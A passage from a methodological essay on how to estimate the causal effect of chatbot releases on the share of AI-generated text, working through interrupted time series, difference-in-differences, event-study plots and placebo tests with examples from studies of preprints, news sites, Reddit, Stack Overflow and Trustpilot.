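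The regression estimates what the series would have been without the release by extending the old trend, β₀ + β₁·T. This is right only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else moved the series at that date. The measurement also has to stay the same, because the regression includes any detector drift after the launch in β₂ or β₃.

### When an effect arrives slowly

A new law applies to everyone from its first day, but people take up a chatbot over months or years. Suppose an archive contains no AI text for six months. A chatbot then comes out, and the AI share in each of the next six months is 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20%. The chatbot causes the whole rise, and the detector makes no mistakes. Two months after the chatbot comes out, another company releases a model that nobody uses. The table shows what an analyst would find at each date.

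| | Real launch | Irrelevant release |
|---|---|---|
| Average share before | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average share after | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Before-and-after difference | 9.2 points | 12.3 points |
| Jump, β₂ | −0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Change of slope, β₃ | 3.9 points a month | 4.4 points a month |

The before-and-after comparison estimates a larger effect for the irrelevant release than for the real launch, because the later date moves two low months into the "before" group. The regression estimates a slightly negative jump at the real launch, well within the margin of error, because a straight line fitted to a steepening curve starts too low. At the irrelevant release, it estimates a statistically significant jump (p < 0.01), and it fits the data more closely with that date than with the real one.

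Shorter windows would help if the effect were quick. In an approach called regression discontinuity in time, economists treat the date as a threshold and compare observations just before and just after it. In the blog post *Regression discontinuity and event* (2017), the economist Francis Diebold says that a break is fairly easy to credit to an event when the windows are narrow, as with high-frequency data on asset returns. With wide windows, the analyst has to model both periods well enough to claim that the event alone explains the change, which Diebold calls "very challenging, but not hopeless". Studies of AI content usually need wide windows. In the example, comparing the single months on either side of the launch shows one of the eventual 20 points. A window of six months on each side captures the whole rise, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed that year.

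### Series that bend long after the launch

Real data look much like the example. In *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, Czuma (2026) counted em-dashes in 69,632 preprints from medRxiv, an archive of medical papers. Chatbots use em-dashes freely, and standard keyboards have no key for them. Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance. The table gives the share of discussion sections with at least one em-dash.

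| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 20.3% |

The interrupted time series shows almost no trend before ChatGPT's launch, a drop at the launch and a clearly steeper trend afterwards. The average share differs by 7.35 points between the periods before and after 30 November 2022. Calculated from Czuma's yearly counts, the difference would be 10.4 points if the data were split at 1 January 2024 and 15.2 points if split at 1 January 2025, although neither is the date of a model release.

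Czuma also ran placebo tests, which repeat an analysis at a date or in a group where no effect should exist. A false launch date of 30 June 2021, tested on preprints from before ChatGPT, gave a change of 0.13 points, indistinguishable from zero. In acknowledgements, which authors have little reason to polish, the share with an em-dash rose by only 0.24 points. These results make a slow change in fashion or in how medRxiv converts its files an unlikely explanation. They can't confirm when the rise began, because a false date in 2024 would have shown a larger effect than the real one.

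The bend in 2024 also doesn't mean that medical authors first turned to chatbots then, because "delve" was already spreading in MDPI's articles in 2023. Em-dashes may have spread later because newer models used more of them, so the date of a break depends partly on which sign of AI writing the analyst counts.

The rise came later still in the US Congress. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, applied a similar plan to 146,239 press releases by members of both chambers. Em-dashes without spaces around them stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and reached 0.22 in 2025. The series hardly moved for two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the regression again found a dip at the launch instead of a jump. But the average after the launch was 1.53 times the average before it, just above the 1.5 that Czuma had set in advance as the smallest important change,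 and tests at three false dates in 2021 and 2022 found no break. An analyst who saw only that ratio and those tests would probably credit the launch.

A new Congress also took office in January 2025 and brought new staff, which could have contributed to the rise. Newly arrived offices can't explain all of it, because em-dash density also rose from 0.103 to 0.192 in the 224 offices present in every year. But those offices may have hired new writers, and Czuma leaves open how much of the change is due to turnover. Czuma also calls the result exploratory because the software left too many place-and-date lines in the text, and these lines contain em-dashes.

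Some series have too few flagged articles to show a break. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* describes a gradual, uneven monthly rise since January 2022, but only 195 of its 7,251 articles were flagged.

### Jumps on small news sites

News sites are the best example of a jump at the launch itself. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) collected 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. The sites were crawled daily, so later rewriting can't have affected the text. The study ran a detector trained on the output of 19 older models and fitted an interrupted time series with an ARIMA model, which predicts each value from the ones before it. The table shows the estimated jump in the flag rate at ChatGPT's release. Asterisks mark statistically significant jumps.

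| Popularity rank | Misinformation sites | Mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.50 points* | 0.04 points |
| Top 10,000 | 0.10 points* | 0.03 points |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.12 points | 0.19 points* |
| Below 10 million | 1.68 points* | 0.79 points* |

The pattern makes sense, because the owner of a small site can automate it in an afternoon, while a large newsroom has editors and rules. Large mainstream sites, an informal comparison group, show no significant jump. Even on misinformation sites, the 0.50-point jump is only about a quarter of the 16-month rise from 0.39% to 2.2%. Hanley and Durumeric state that their analysis is not causal.

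The levels of the flagged share are less reliable than its jumps. Hanley and Durumeric set the detector to flag about 1% of human articles, and it flagged 1.07% of all articles in January 2022, so most of the early flags could be false alarms. The detector's sensitivity probably fell at the launch, which violates the condition that measurement stays the same. It caught 97% of the machine text in its main tests but only 64% of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. If the new articles were like those rewrites, the 0.50-point jump in flagged articles corresponds to about 0.8 points of AI text.

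Hanley and Durumeric also counted articles containing phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail, such as "as an AI language model". The number seems to have risen from none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. This method doesn't use a detector, but some of the articles probably quote a chatbot on purpose. Forbes and the technology site The Register are among the sites with the most such articles.

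*Echoes of Automation* reports larger relative changes, with a tenfold rise in AI-written opinion articles at local newspapers and an 8.6-fold rise at college ones. These figures come from comparing 2020–2022 with 2023–2024, without modelling a trend. Even a small increase also gives a large multiple when the starting share is close to zero, and the college sample shrank from 838 articles in 2020 to 301 in 2024.

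### Placebo dates that fail

Two studies of news headlines show what can go wrong with long, precise series. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) averaged 451 million headlines and link texts from September 2016 to June 2023 into 708 daily values. They tested 175 grammatical features, such as the frequency of pronouns, for a lasting change after the launches of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

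Brogly and McElroy also tested earlier models, expecting to find little. But many features changed after the release of GPT-1, GPT-2 or GPT-3, which few people used, or after the announcement of Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public could never try. They discarded 91 features for this reason and kept 13, so seven of every eight features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot had also changed after a model that can't have affected headlines.

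Even the 13 are doubtful. Seven of them have a "yes" for GPT-3 or Gopher in the paper's results, which seems to mean that they changed after one of the placebo dates too. At a 5% significance level, 350 regressions should also produce about 17 false positives if nothing has changed. Brogly and McElroy conclude that the chatbots' influence on headlines may have been limited, but their method could hardly have distinguished a modest effect from so many spurious ones.

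One likely reason for the spurious breaks is autocorrelation, where each day's error resembles the previous day's. Ordinary regression assumes that errors are independent, so its standard errors are too small when autocorrelation is positive. If errors one day apart have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further day, the true variance of a long series' average is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance calculated by assuming independence. At ρ = 0.5 the variance is three times as large, so the correct standard error is about 1.7 times as large. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of dealing with autocorrelation on 190 published series.

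Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, used simulations to test three common remedies for autocorrelation. The Prais–Winsten method estimates the autocorrelation and transforms the data to remove it, the Newey–West method keeps the ordinary estimates but widens their standard errors, and ARMA models describe the dependence between errors directly. All three need enough data, so Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, varied both the length of the series and the strength of the autocorrelation. ICLR's peer reviews yield one reading a year, which is far too few to estimate autocorrelation.

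Brogly and McElroy did not correct for autocorrelation, and they list this as a limitation. McCutcheon and Brogly (2024) analysed the same headlines earlier, in *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023*. They scored each headline for clickbait and modelled the autocorrelation in the daily averages. They then found neither a significant jump at ChatGPT's launch (p = 0.90) nor a significant change of slope (p = 0.48).

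This is weak evidence that the launch had no effect. The estimated change in slope was about 1.5 times as large as the one McCutcheon and Brogly found after the World Health Organization's COVID-19 declarations, but its standard error was six times as large, because the data end seven months after the launch. A clickbait score is also a poor measure of AI text, since a chatbot can write headlines that aren't clickbait.

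Their significant results show that a change of slope identifies a date poorly. Clickbait grew significantly faster after the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, after it declared a pandemic in March, and after the US election in November. The three estimates are nearly identical, and the three regressions fit the data almost equally well. The series bends in or around 2020, but we can't tell from it which of the three events was responsible.

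### Getting the date wrong

Studies that match rises to releases by eye can credit a release with a rise that began before it. La Cava and colleagues date the first measurable increase in AI text on Reddit to November 2022, "coinciding with" ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT came out on November 30, so it can hardly explain that month's figure. In the forum for teenagers, their detector had found modest signs of AI text even earlier. They also link high shares of AI text in early 2023 to GPT-4, which came out in March, although the share in that forum's comments peaked in February.

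*The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (Askitas, 2025) analyzes 16,201 abstracts of economics working papers published since 2010 by the research institute IZA. It regresses measures of style on a linear trend, many controls and an indicator for papers from after March 2023. The average word became 0.089 letters longer after that date, or about 18 extra characters in a 200-word abstract.

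To turn this into a rate of AI use, Askitas took abstracts from 2010 to 2020 and pretended a launch had happened in March 2018. Average word length in the original abstracts barely changed at that date (0.0001 letters). When GPT-3.5 rewrote all the later abstracts, it rose by 0.513 letters. Rewriting only 16% of them reproduced the real shift, so Askitas puts AI use after March 2023 at 16% or more, assuming chatbots caused the whole shift. A classifier gives another estimate. Its average score rose from 13% in 2010–2020 to 32% after March 2023, a difference of 19 points. But the interval printed for that difference is 7.9 to 12.0 points, which excludes 19, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

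Askitas gives March 2023 as the public release date of "ChatGPT-3.5", but ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 from its release on 30 November 2022, and the main release of March 2023 was GPT-4. One of Askitas's own chart captions also dates ChatGPT's release to November 2022. Askitas's regressions therefore include three months in which authors could use ChatGPT as untreated. This error changes little if few authors used it then, but if use was growing, the later date inflates the estimate, as the irrelevant release did in the example.

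The 2018 placebo test can't reveal the mistake, because it shows only that word length had no break in a quiet period. A false date in late 2023 would probably have looked as convincing as the chosen one. The regression also has a term for a jump but none for a change of slope, so it can't distinguish an abrupt shift from a gradual one. Askitas calls the shift abrupt, but word length rises only after a delay in the analysis by institution.

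### Why the inference is still strong for ChatGPT

The design's weaknesses matter less at ChatGPT's launch than at any later date, mainly because the baseline was flat and near zero, so the result hardly depends on how the analyst extends the old trend. Even if Pew's flag rate for .com pages had climbed by the full width of its narrow pre-launch range every 18 months, it would have reached only about 1.2% by January 2026, a small fraction of the actual figure. The method of extending the trend matters much more for common words such as "comprehensive", which were already spreading before the launch.

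The order of events is also evidence that the launch caused the rise. The flagged share jumped on small news sites at the launch and rose in machine-learning peer reviews within a year, while em-dashes spread in medical preprints in 2024 and in congressional press releases in 2025. If each field had changed for its own reasons, some should have changed just as sharply before November 2022, but the known exceptions, such as the early rise in some marker words, are small. Agreement between methods also supports a causal link, because classifiers, mixture estimates and word counts have different weaknesses and all show large rises after the launch and little or nothing before it.

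Other possible causes each explain only part of the evidence. Grammar and translation software was already spreading well before the launch, and a new Congress can't affect medical preprints. There is also direct evidence of chatbot use. The share of medRxiv preprints that declared the use of generative AI rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 3.6% in 2025. In 2025, 32% of the preprints that declared it had an em-dash in the discussion section, compared with 20% of the rest.

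These arguments support an effect of usable chatbots in general rather than the launch alone, because the gap above the old trend also includes the effects of everything released later. In Congress, little changed until 2025, so the launch was at most a necessary condition for the rise there.

The same reasoning is far weaker for later models. By the time GPT-4o came out, the prior trend β₁ was no longer close to zero in most of these collections, so the estimated effect depends on how the analyst extends a curve of unknown shape. An analyst who extended it as a straight line would have attributed any acceleration already under way to GPT-4o.

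## When does a comparison group identify the effect of a launch?

An interrupted time series estimates the world without a release by extending an old trend. Difference-in-differences uses a second group instead, one that the release affected less or not at all. It takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period:

estimate = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

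*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) applies this to AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's rules exclude sexually explicit Reddit communities from the summaries but not from its ordinary results, so these communities can serve as a comparison group. The study dates the launch to 15 August 2024, when Google extended the summaries from the United States to six more countries. The table gives the average number of comments per community per day.

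| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,683 general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| 34,329 adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +12.6 |

The estimated effect of the summaries under this design is 12.6 extra comments a day, or 12.0% of the earlier average. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 9.2 because it ignores the decline in the adult communities.

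The subtraction gives the effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is the parallel-trends assumption. The groups may start at different levels, since a constant gap cancels. But the assumption can hold for changes in comments or for changes in percent, and here it can hold for at most one of them. The adult communities lost 3.4 comments a day, or 10.7%. If the general communities would also have lost 3.4 comments, the summaries added 12.6 comments a day. If they would have lost 10.7%, they would have fallen to 94.1 comments a day, and the summaries added 20.4. Google had also shown the summaries to all US users since May, so the "before" months already include some of the effect, and the estimate is probably too low.

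### What detector error does to the subtraction

A study of AI content has flag rates, q = F + J·p, to subtract instead of true shares. If F and J stay constant within each group, F cancels out of that group's own change, even if one group has a much higher F than the other. What remains, with E for the exposed group and C for the comparison group, is

estimate from flag rates = J_E·Δp_E − J_C·Δp_C.

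When J is the same in both groups, this is J times the true difference, so the estimate is too small but has the right sign. The analyst can divide it by J to recover the true difference.

When J differs, the estimate splits into two parts:

(average J)·(Δp_E − Δp_C) + (J_E − J_C)·(average Δp).

The second part is a false effect, and it grows with the spread of AI text in both groups. Here is an invented case in which the AI share rises by 20 points everywhere:

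| | English pages | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share, before and after | 5%, 25% | 5%, 25% |
| False-positive rate F | 2% | 10% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Flag rate, before and after | 5.5%, 19.5% | 11.75%, 18.75% |
| Rise in flag rate | 14 points | 7 points |

An analyst who used the other languages as the comparison group would report that the launch added seven points more AI text to English pages, although the true difference is zero. The gap in J is realistic, since Visokay and colleagues found a gap of about this size for Open Pangram.

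The same gap can hide a real effect. If the AI share rose by 10 points on English pages and by 20 on the others, the flag rate would rise by seven points in both groups, and the design would show no difference.

Dividing each group's change by its own J before subtracting corrects the problem. In the table, 14/0.70 and 7/0.35 both equal 20 points. The correction requires measuring J in each group.

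Detector drift is harder to remove, because it may not cancel even when it is identical in both groups. Suppose AI text stays at 40% of the exposed group and 10% of the comparison group, and people in both groups switch to a new model whose text the detector catches 30 points less often. The flag rate falls by 12 points in the exposed group and by 3 in the comparison group, so the estimated effect is a nine-point drop in AI text, even though the amount of AI text didn't change. A comparison group removes this kind of drift only if it contains about as much AI text as the exposed group.

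### Scores instead of flags on Reddit

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki used raw detector scores, so they did not have to choose a cut-off. To find out whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human posting, they compared communities that give practical advice, for example on law, tax or computer repair, with hobby communities such as knitting and houseplants.

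Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gives higher scores to more machine-like text. If human posts average a score of μ and AI posts average μ + S, then a community with an AI share of p averages μ + p·S. The separation S multiplies the AI share, as J does for flag rates. To measure S, Ibrahim and Zaki took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT, had four models write new posts under the same titles, and scored both sets. S ranged from 1.56 for GLM-5.2 to 2.48 for GPT-4o.

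Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the average score fell by 0.102 in the advice communities and by 0.155 in the hobby communities, a difference-in-differences of +0.053. Dividing this by S gives an estimated rise in the AI share of posts that was between 0.053/2.48 = 2.1 and 0.053/1.56 = 3.4 percentage points larger in the advice communities. A difference of 5.1 points would be enough to hide an 8.3% fall in human posting, the smallest decline that earlier work had reported for Reddit. Even the highest estimate is below 5.1 points, but three of the four confidence intervals extend above that threshold.

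The result is fragile because the effect is small. Scores fell in both groups, and the estimate is positive only because they fell further in the hobby communities. The shift common to all of Reddit was larger than the effect, so a slight difference between the groups in how human writing changed could account for the whole estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that the comparison would not cancel out a change in who writes in a group. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in early 2024 and began showing AI Overviews a few months later, and both may have brought new people to the advice communities in particular.

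A problem similar to unequal J arises if S differs between the groups. The 300 calibration posts came from advice and emotional-support communities, and none came from hobby communities. If S were 2.48 in the advice communities but 1.95 in the hobby ones, an equal ten-point rise in AI text would produce the whole +0.053.

The comments under the posts show no relative increase. Binoculars, which detects AI comments better than Fast-DetectGPT, measured a change of between −0.5 and −0.8 points. Both detectors would miss most comments by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, the two models that are hardest to detect.

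### When the comparison group has the chatbot too

Google's rules excluded the adult communities from its summaries, but no such rule keeps a group of writers from using a chatbot that is available worldwide. After such a launch, difference-in-differences estimates the effect on the more exposed group minus the effect on the comparison group. If a chatbot raises the AI share by 20 points in the more exposed group and by 8 in the comparison group, the estimate is 12. This correctly estimates the effect of the additional exposure but understates the chatbot's total effect on the more exposed group.

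In Sun and colleagues' social media data, the estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. By the second half of 2024, Medium's flag rate had risen 34.0 points more than Reddit's but 1.7 points less than Quora's. Using Quora as the comparison group would therefore give a slightly negative estimate, even though Medium's users had clearly taken up chatbots in large numbers.

For ChatGPT's launch, a comparison group can therefore make the estimate worse. With a baseline near zero, the before-and-after difference already measures the effect of chatbots' arrival, and subtracting the change in a group that also uses them removes part of that effect. A comparison group is more useful when the outcome was already changing for other reasons, as the number of posts on a website usually is.

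Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is an example. It had about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 and about 60,000 before ChatGPT's launch, then fell to about 40,000 within six months. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, looked for similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. They chose four:

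- The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.
- Mathematics and Math Overflow, for university-level and research mathematics, because the free ChatGPT of the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

The regression models the logarithm of weekly posts using an indicator for each site, an indicator for each week, and a term that equals one for Stack Overflow after the launch. The site indicators account for constant differences in size, and the week indicators account for shocks common to all five sites. Posting on Stack Overflow averaged about 15% less over the six months than expected from the comparison sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end.

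del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors call the 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China reach ChatGPT through private networks and some mathematicians use it too. That is right if ChatGPT also reduced posting on the comparison sites and nothing else set Stack Overflow apart. Both conditions are open to doubt. The comparison period began in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war could have moved posting on the Russian site in either direction. With only one exposed site, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, anything else that affected Stack Overflow alone remains in the estimate.

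The study counts posts and does not estimate how many are AI-generated, but the number of human posts also affects the AI share. On a site with 95 human and 5 AI posts a day, a 25% fall in human posts raises the AI share from 5% to 6.6% even if the number of AI posts stays the same.

When everyone is exposed, researchers can compare degrees of exposure. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether grades rose more after ChatGPT in courses that give more weight to unsupervised work, such as essays and problem sets. Only nine courses in the sample had no such work, too few to serve as a comparison group. The regression estimates the effect of moving from no unsupervised work to only unsupervised work, which requires a stronger version of parallel trends. Grades in courses with a lot of unsupervised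 work must change as grades in the other courses would have changed with the same amount.

They fixed each course's exposure at its 2019 level so that assessment changes made in response to ChatGPT could not move courses between groups. The estimated effect on grades was 0.010 points on a four-point scale with the 2019 measure, but 0.115 with exposure averaged over the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, when many courses had temporarily moved to take-home work. A study of AI content has the same problem if it divides websites into heavy and light AI users by their current flag rates, because this groups them by the outcome.

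### Words as the comparison group

Maryam Feyzollahi and Nima Rafizadeh compared words instead of communities or courses. They followed 25 terms that language models favour, such as "underscore" and "nuance", in 25 leading economics journals over 24 years, with traditional economics vocabulary as the control (UMass Amherst, *Study Finds Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers*). The blog post *How prevalent is large language model use in the write-up of economics* (2025) quotes their main result, a rise of 4.76 percentage points in the frequency of the favoured terms relative to the controls, which is the average of 2.85 points in 2023 and 6.67 in 2024.

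Articles don't divide neatly into exposed and unexposed, so it is sensible to compare words like "nuance" with control words in the same journals. This controls for changes in what the journals publish, as long as those changes affect both sets of words equally. But Feyzollahi and Rafizadeh picked control words, such as "coefficient", partly because their use had been stable over the whole period. Subtracting a series that hardly moves gives nearly the same result as a before-and-after comparison. If economists were already using words like "nuance" more often, subtracting the control words would not remove that trend.

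The 2023 figure is surprisingly high because papers in this field often spend a year or more in review, so many articles published that year must have had a first draft before ChatGPT existed. Authors may have polished them with a chatbot during revision, but part of the 2.85 points could also come from an earlier trend.

The blog post concludes that AI use in academic economics is small but growing quickly. The figures don't support "small", because 4.76 points is a change in word frequency, not the share of papers that are AI-assisted. If the figure is the change in the share of papers containing a typical listed word, and AI-assisted papers are 20 points more likely than others to contain it, then 4.76 points corresponds to about 24% of papers being AI-assisted. Feyzollahi and Rafizadeh consider their estimates conservative, partly because authors may edit out the telltale words.

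### Event-study plots

Nobody can observe whether trends would have stayed parallel after a launch, so researchers usually check whether they were parallel before it. An event-study plot shows a separate estimate for every period. The estimate for period k is

β_k = (gap between the groups in period k) − (gap in a reference period before the launch).

If the groups moved together before the launch, the estimates for the pre-launch periods scatter around zero. The post-launch estimates show how the effect builds up, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that it appears all at once or grows linearly. This suits chatbots, which people adopt gradually. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate a separate effect for each of the 25 weeks after ChatGPT's release, using the week before the release as the reference.

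Ibrahim and Zaki also used placebo dates to check for an effect on the number of posts. They compared December 2022 through May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings, then repeated the comparison at 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed. The table shows the change in monthly posts relative to 90 hobby communities.

| Type of community | At ChatGPT's launch | Average at the 66 placebo dates | Range at the placebo dates |
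|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Emotional support (29) | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

The curiosity communities, where people ask questions for fun, shrank by 18.3% at the launch. The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.002), and a chatbot is an obvious substitute for these communities. But they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the hobby communities for at least five years. An analyst who tested only the launch date would have attributed the decline to ChatGPT.

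The support communities fit this account less well, because they had been growing relative to the hobby groups and then stopped. Their placebo estimates vary a lot, so the change in growth is weak evidence of an effect. The advice communities show no consistent drift, and they are the only one of the three groups for which parallel trends look plausible on average.

These checks apply only to the number of posts. Ibrahim and Zaki scored no text from before 2021, so they have no placebo estimates for the two-to-three-point rise in AI text.

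### Why a flat pre-trend proves little

A plot may show no significant differences before the launch only because the data are too noisy to reveal them. The economist Jonathan Roth argued in 2022 that researchers should calculate how large a violation their test would probably miss. To do this, they find the steady drift that the test would detect only half the time and calculate how much bias it would cause.

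Zumel Dumlao and colleagues made this calculation for their grades. Their test would miss a drift of 0.013 grade points a semester half the time. The semesters after ChatGPT's launch are on average 9.5 semesters later than their reference point, autumn 2019, so this drift would add up to a bias of 0.121 points. That is as large as the effect an earlier study at a Texas university reported (0.12), and much larger than Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' own estimate of 0.010. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether an effect of that size is real or comes from a slow divergence between the two kinds of course.

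Publishing an estimate only if the pre-trend looks flat can also increase bias. When the groups really are diverging, the samples that pass this test are those in which chance hid the divergence, and estimates from those samples can be more biased than average.

### Bounds on the violation

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed a more useful procedure in 2023. Instead of asking whether parallel trends hold, the analyst assumes a limit on how badly they fail and calculates which effects remain compatible with the data. One kind of limit allows the groups to diverge along a straight line of any slope. Another uses the largest departure seen before the event as the yardstick for departures after it. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues applied both to their estimate for grades:

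| Assumed violation of parallel trends | Effects on grades compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| None | −0.080 to 0.088 |
| A straight-line divergence of any slope | −0.118 to 0.057 |
| As large as the largest deviation before the pandemic | −0.528 to 0.580 |

If the groups diverge in a straight line, the data exclude an increase of more than about 0.06 points, a fifth of the step from B to B+. If the violation can be as large as the biggest deviation before the pandemic, the range is more than six times as wide as in the first row and includes changes of nearly two grade steps in either direction. All three ranges include zero, but the last is so wide that a result of "no significant effect" gives very little information about the size of the effect.

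The pandemic is a separate problem because it affected courses with much unsupervised work differently from the others, and its effects faded slowly. The estimate of 0.010 depends on the assumption that this difference had disappeared by 2023. If it persisted in full, the estimate is 0.071 and statistically significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues report both estimates and draw conclusions only where the two agree.

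Such bounds could be tight for AI content around ChatGPT's launch, because flag rates such as Pew's had hardly changed before it. For a model released in 2025, the groups would already have been adopting chatbots at different speeds, so the deviations before the release would be larger and the range of compatible effects wider.

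## Can the effect of one particular release be separated from the others?

A comparison group removes changes that affect everyone equally. It does much less to separate the effects of two models when the second comes out while people are still adopting the first, which is now usual. The rewriting experiment with PNAS abstracts covered 23 model versions that three companies released within 38 months, about one every seven weeks. By November 2026, Google alone had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

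Suppose that release k comes out at date t_k and that its effect on the AI share, g_k, depends on the time since then. The share at date t is

p(t) = b(t) + Σ g_k(t − t_k),

where b(t) is the share without any of the releases and the sum runs over all releases so far. If an effect takes a year to build up and a new model arrives every seven weeks, each month's figure contains parts of about seven curves, and the data show only their sum. Even the sum is a simplification, because people who move from one model to its successor add no AI text, though the move may change the detector's sensitivity. Shorter windows don't help with that, because sensitivity changes as fast as users switch.

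### Dividing a trend at release dates

Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, tried to find which OpenAI release had most influenced the style of computer science articles. They scored articles from January 2021 to January 2025 with Binoculars and sorted them by date into five periods, one before ChatGPT and one after each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their regression compares the average score in each later period with the average before ChatGPT, controlling for the journal's rank and the author's citation record.

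This design attributes everything that happened before a release to that release. In the invented series below, AI text grows by 0.4 points a month from ChatGPT's launch onwards, and no later release changes that pace.

| Period begins with | Length in months | Average AI share | Rise over previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.5 | 0.7% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 4.2% | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 7.4% | +3.2 |
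| GPT-4o mini | 6.5 | 9.1% | +1.7 |

GPT-4o mini appears to have 13 times the effect of the original ChatGPT when both are compared with the years before ChatGPT. When each period is instead compared with the previous one, GPT-4 appears to have the largest effect, mainly because its period is the longest. Publication delays make it even harder to separate the effects, since many articles published in the months after GPT-4o mini's release must have been written before it.

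Effects can also take longer to appear than the gap between releases. In the medical preprints Czuma studied, em-dashes began to spread only about nine months after ChatGPT's launch. If a new model came out every seven weeks, about five more would be released during such a delay.

### A week on either side of each announcement

Lerman and colleagues avoid overlap by looking only at the seven days before and the seven days after each of their ten OpenAI dates, leaving out the day itself. The closest two dates, 18 July and 9 August 2024, are 22 days apart, so these windows never overlap, though windows of 14 days on each side would.

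The treated group is Trustpilot's unverified reviews, which anyone can post. The control group is the verified reviews, which are harder to fake in bulk because Trustpilot has linked them to a confirmed transaction. The windows contain 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies. The outcomes are the reviews' star ratings, number, length and similarity to one another. The study uses no detector, so false positives and detector drift can't affect the results.

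The table shows how unverified reviews changed relative to verified ones. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Dates | Average rating (stars) | Share of one-star reviews | Share of five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model releases | −0.032* | +0.70 points* | −0.86 points* |
| Four price cuts | −0.005 | −0.02 points | −0.16 points |
| Two dates with both | −0.011 | +0.20 points | −0.34 points |
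| All ten | −0.017* | +0.34 points* | −0.46 points* |

The gap between releases and price cuts is about two and a half standard errors for the average rating, so it is unlikely to be chance. The estimates for the two mixed dates are too imprecise to tell apart from either group. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms use new models to write bad reviews of their competitors. Before the announcements, ratings in the two groups had moved in parallel.

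They count 1 March 2023 as a price cut, but OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's model to outside developers that day, so the date arguably belongs with the releases. Ratings of unverified reviews fell after it too (p = 0.044), which strengthens their conclusion about releases.

Other details fit less well. GPT-4o mini was by far the cheapest of the text models released in 2024, yet it has the smallest average effect of the four releases. The clearest effect follows o1-mini, which cost 20 times as much per input token. The fourth release was a model for live conversation, an odd choice for writing reviews. Lerman and colleagues also expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other more, but the similarity of unverified reviews did not change. After model releases, there were more days on which a company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews. But when they analysed the ten dates separately, the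 two groups had already diverged on this measure before seven of the dates.

The list of dates contains only OpenAI's announcements. Google presented Gemini 1.5 Flash the day after GPT-4o, and Meta released Llama 3.1 five days after GPT-4o mini. A seven-day window can't separate the effects of releases this close together, and the verified reviews don't help, because people who post fake reviews could have switched to any of the new models. Narrow windows also miss slow adoption. The design can show that something happened in the week of a release, but not how much the release changed the amount of AI text over the following year.

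### Tools and bans that reached some places first

One release's effect is easier to separate when the product reaches some people before others. Both groups experience other companies' releases at the same time, so comparing the groups removes the effects of those releases if both respond to them equally. The petition site Change.org, Italy's data protection authority and the moderators of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites all created such differences in 2023 or shortly before.

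| Setting | What differed | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Use of a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change.org | The United States, Britain and Canada got a drafting tool on 2 October 2023 | Australia, which got it eleven weeks later | Style of petitions, comments, signatures | Checks only |
| Italy | The authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April | Austria, France and Spain | Daily coding activity on GitHub | None |
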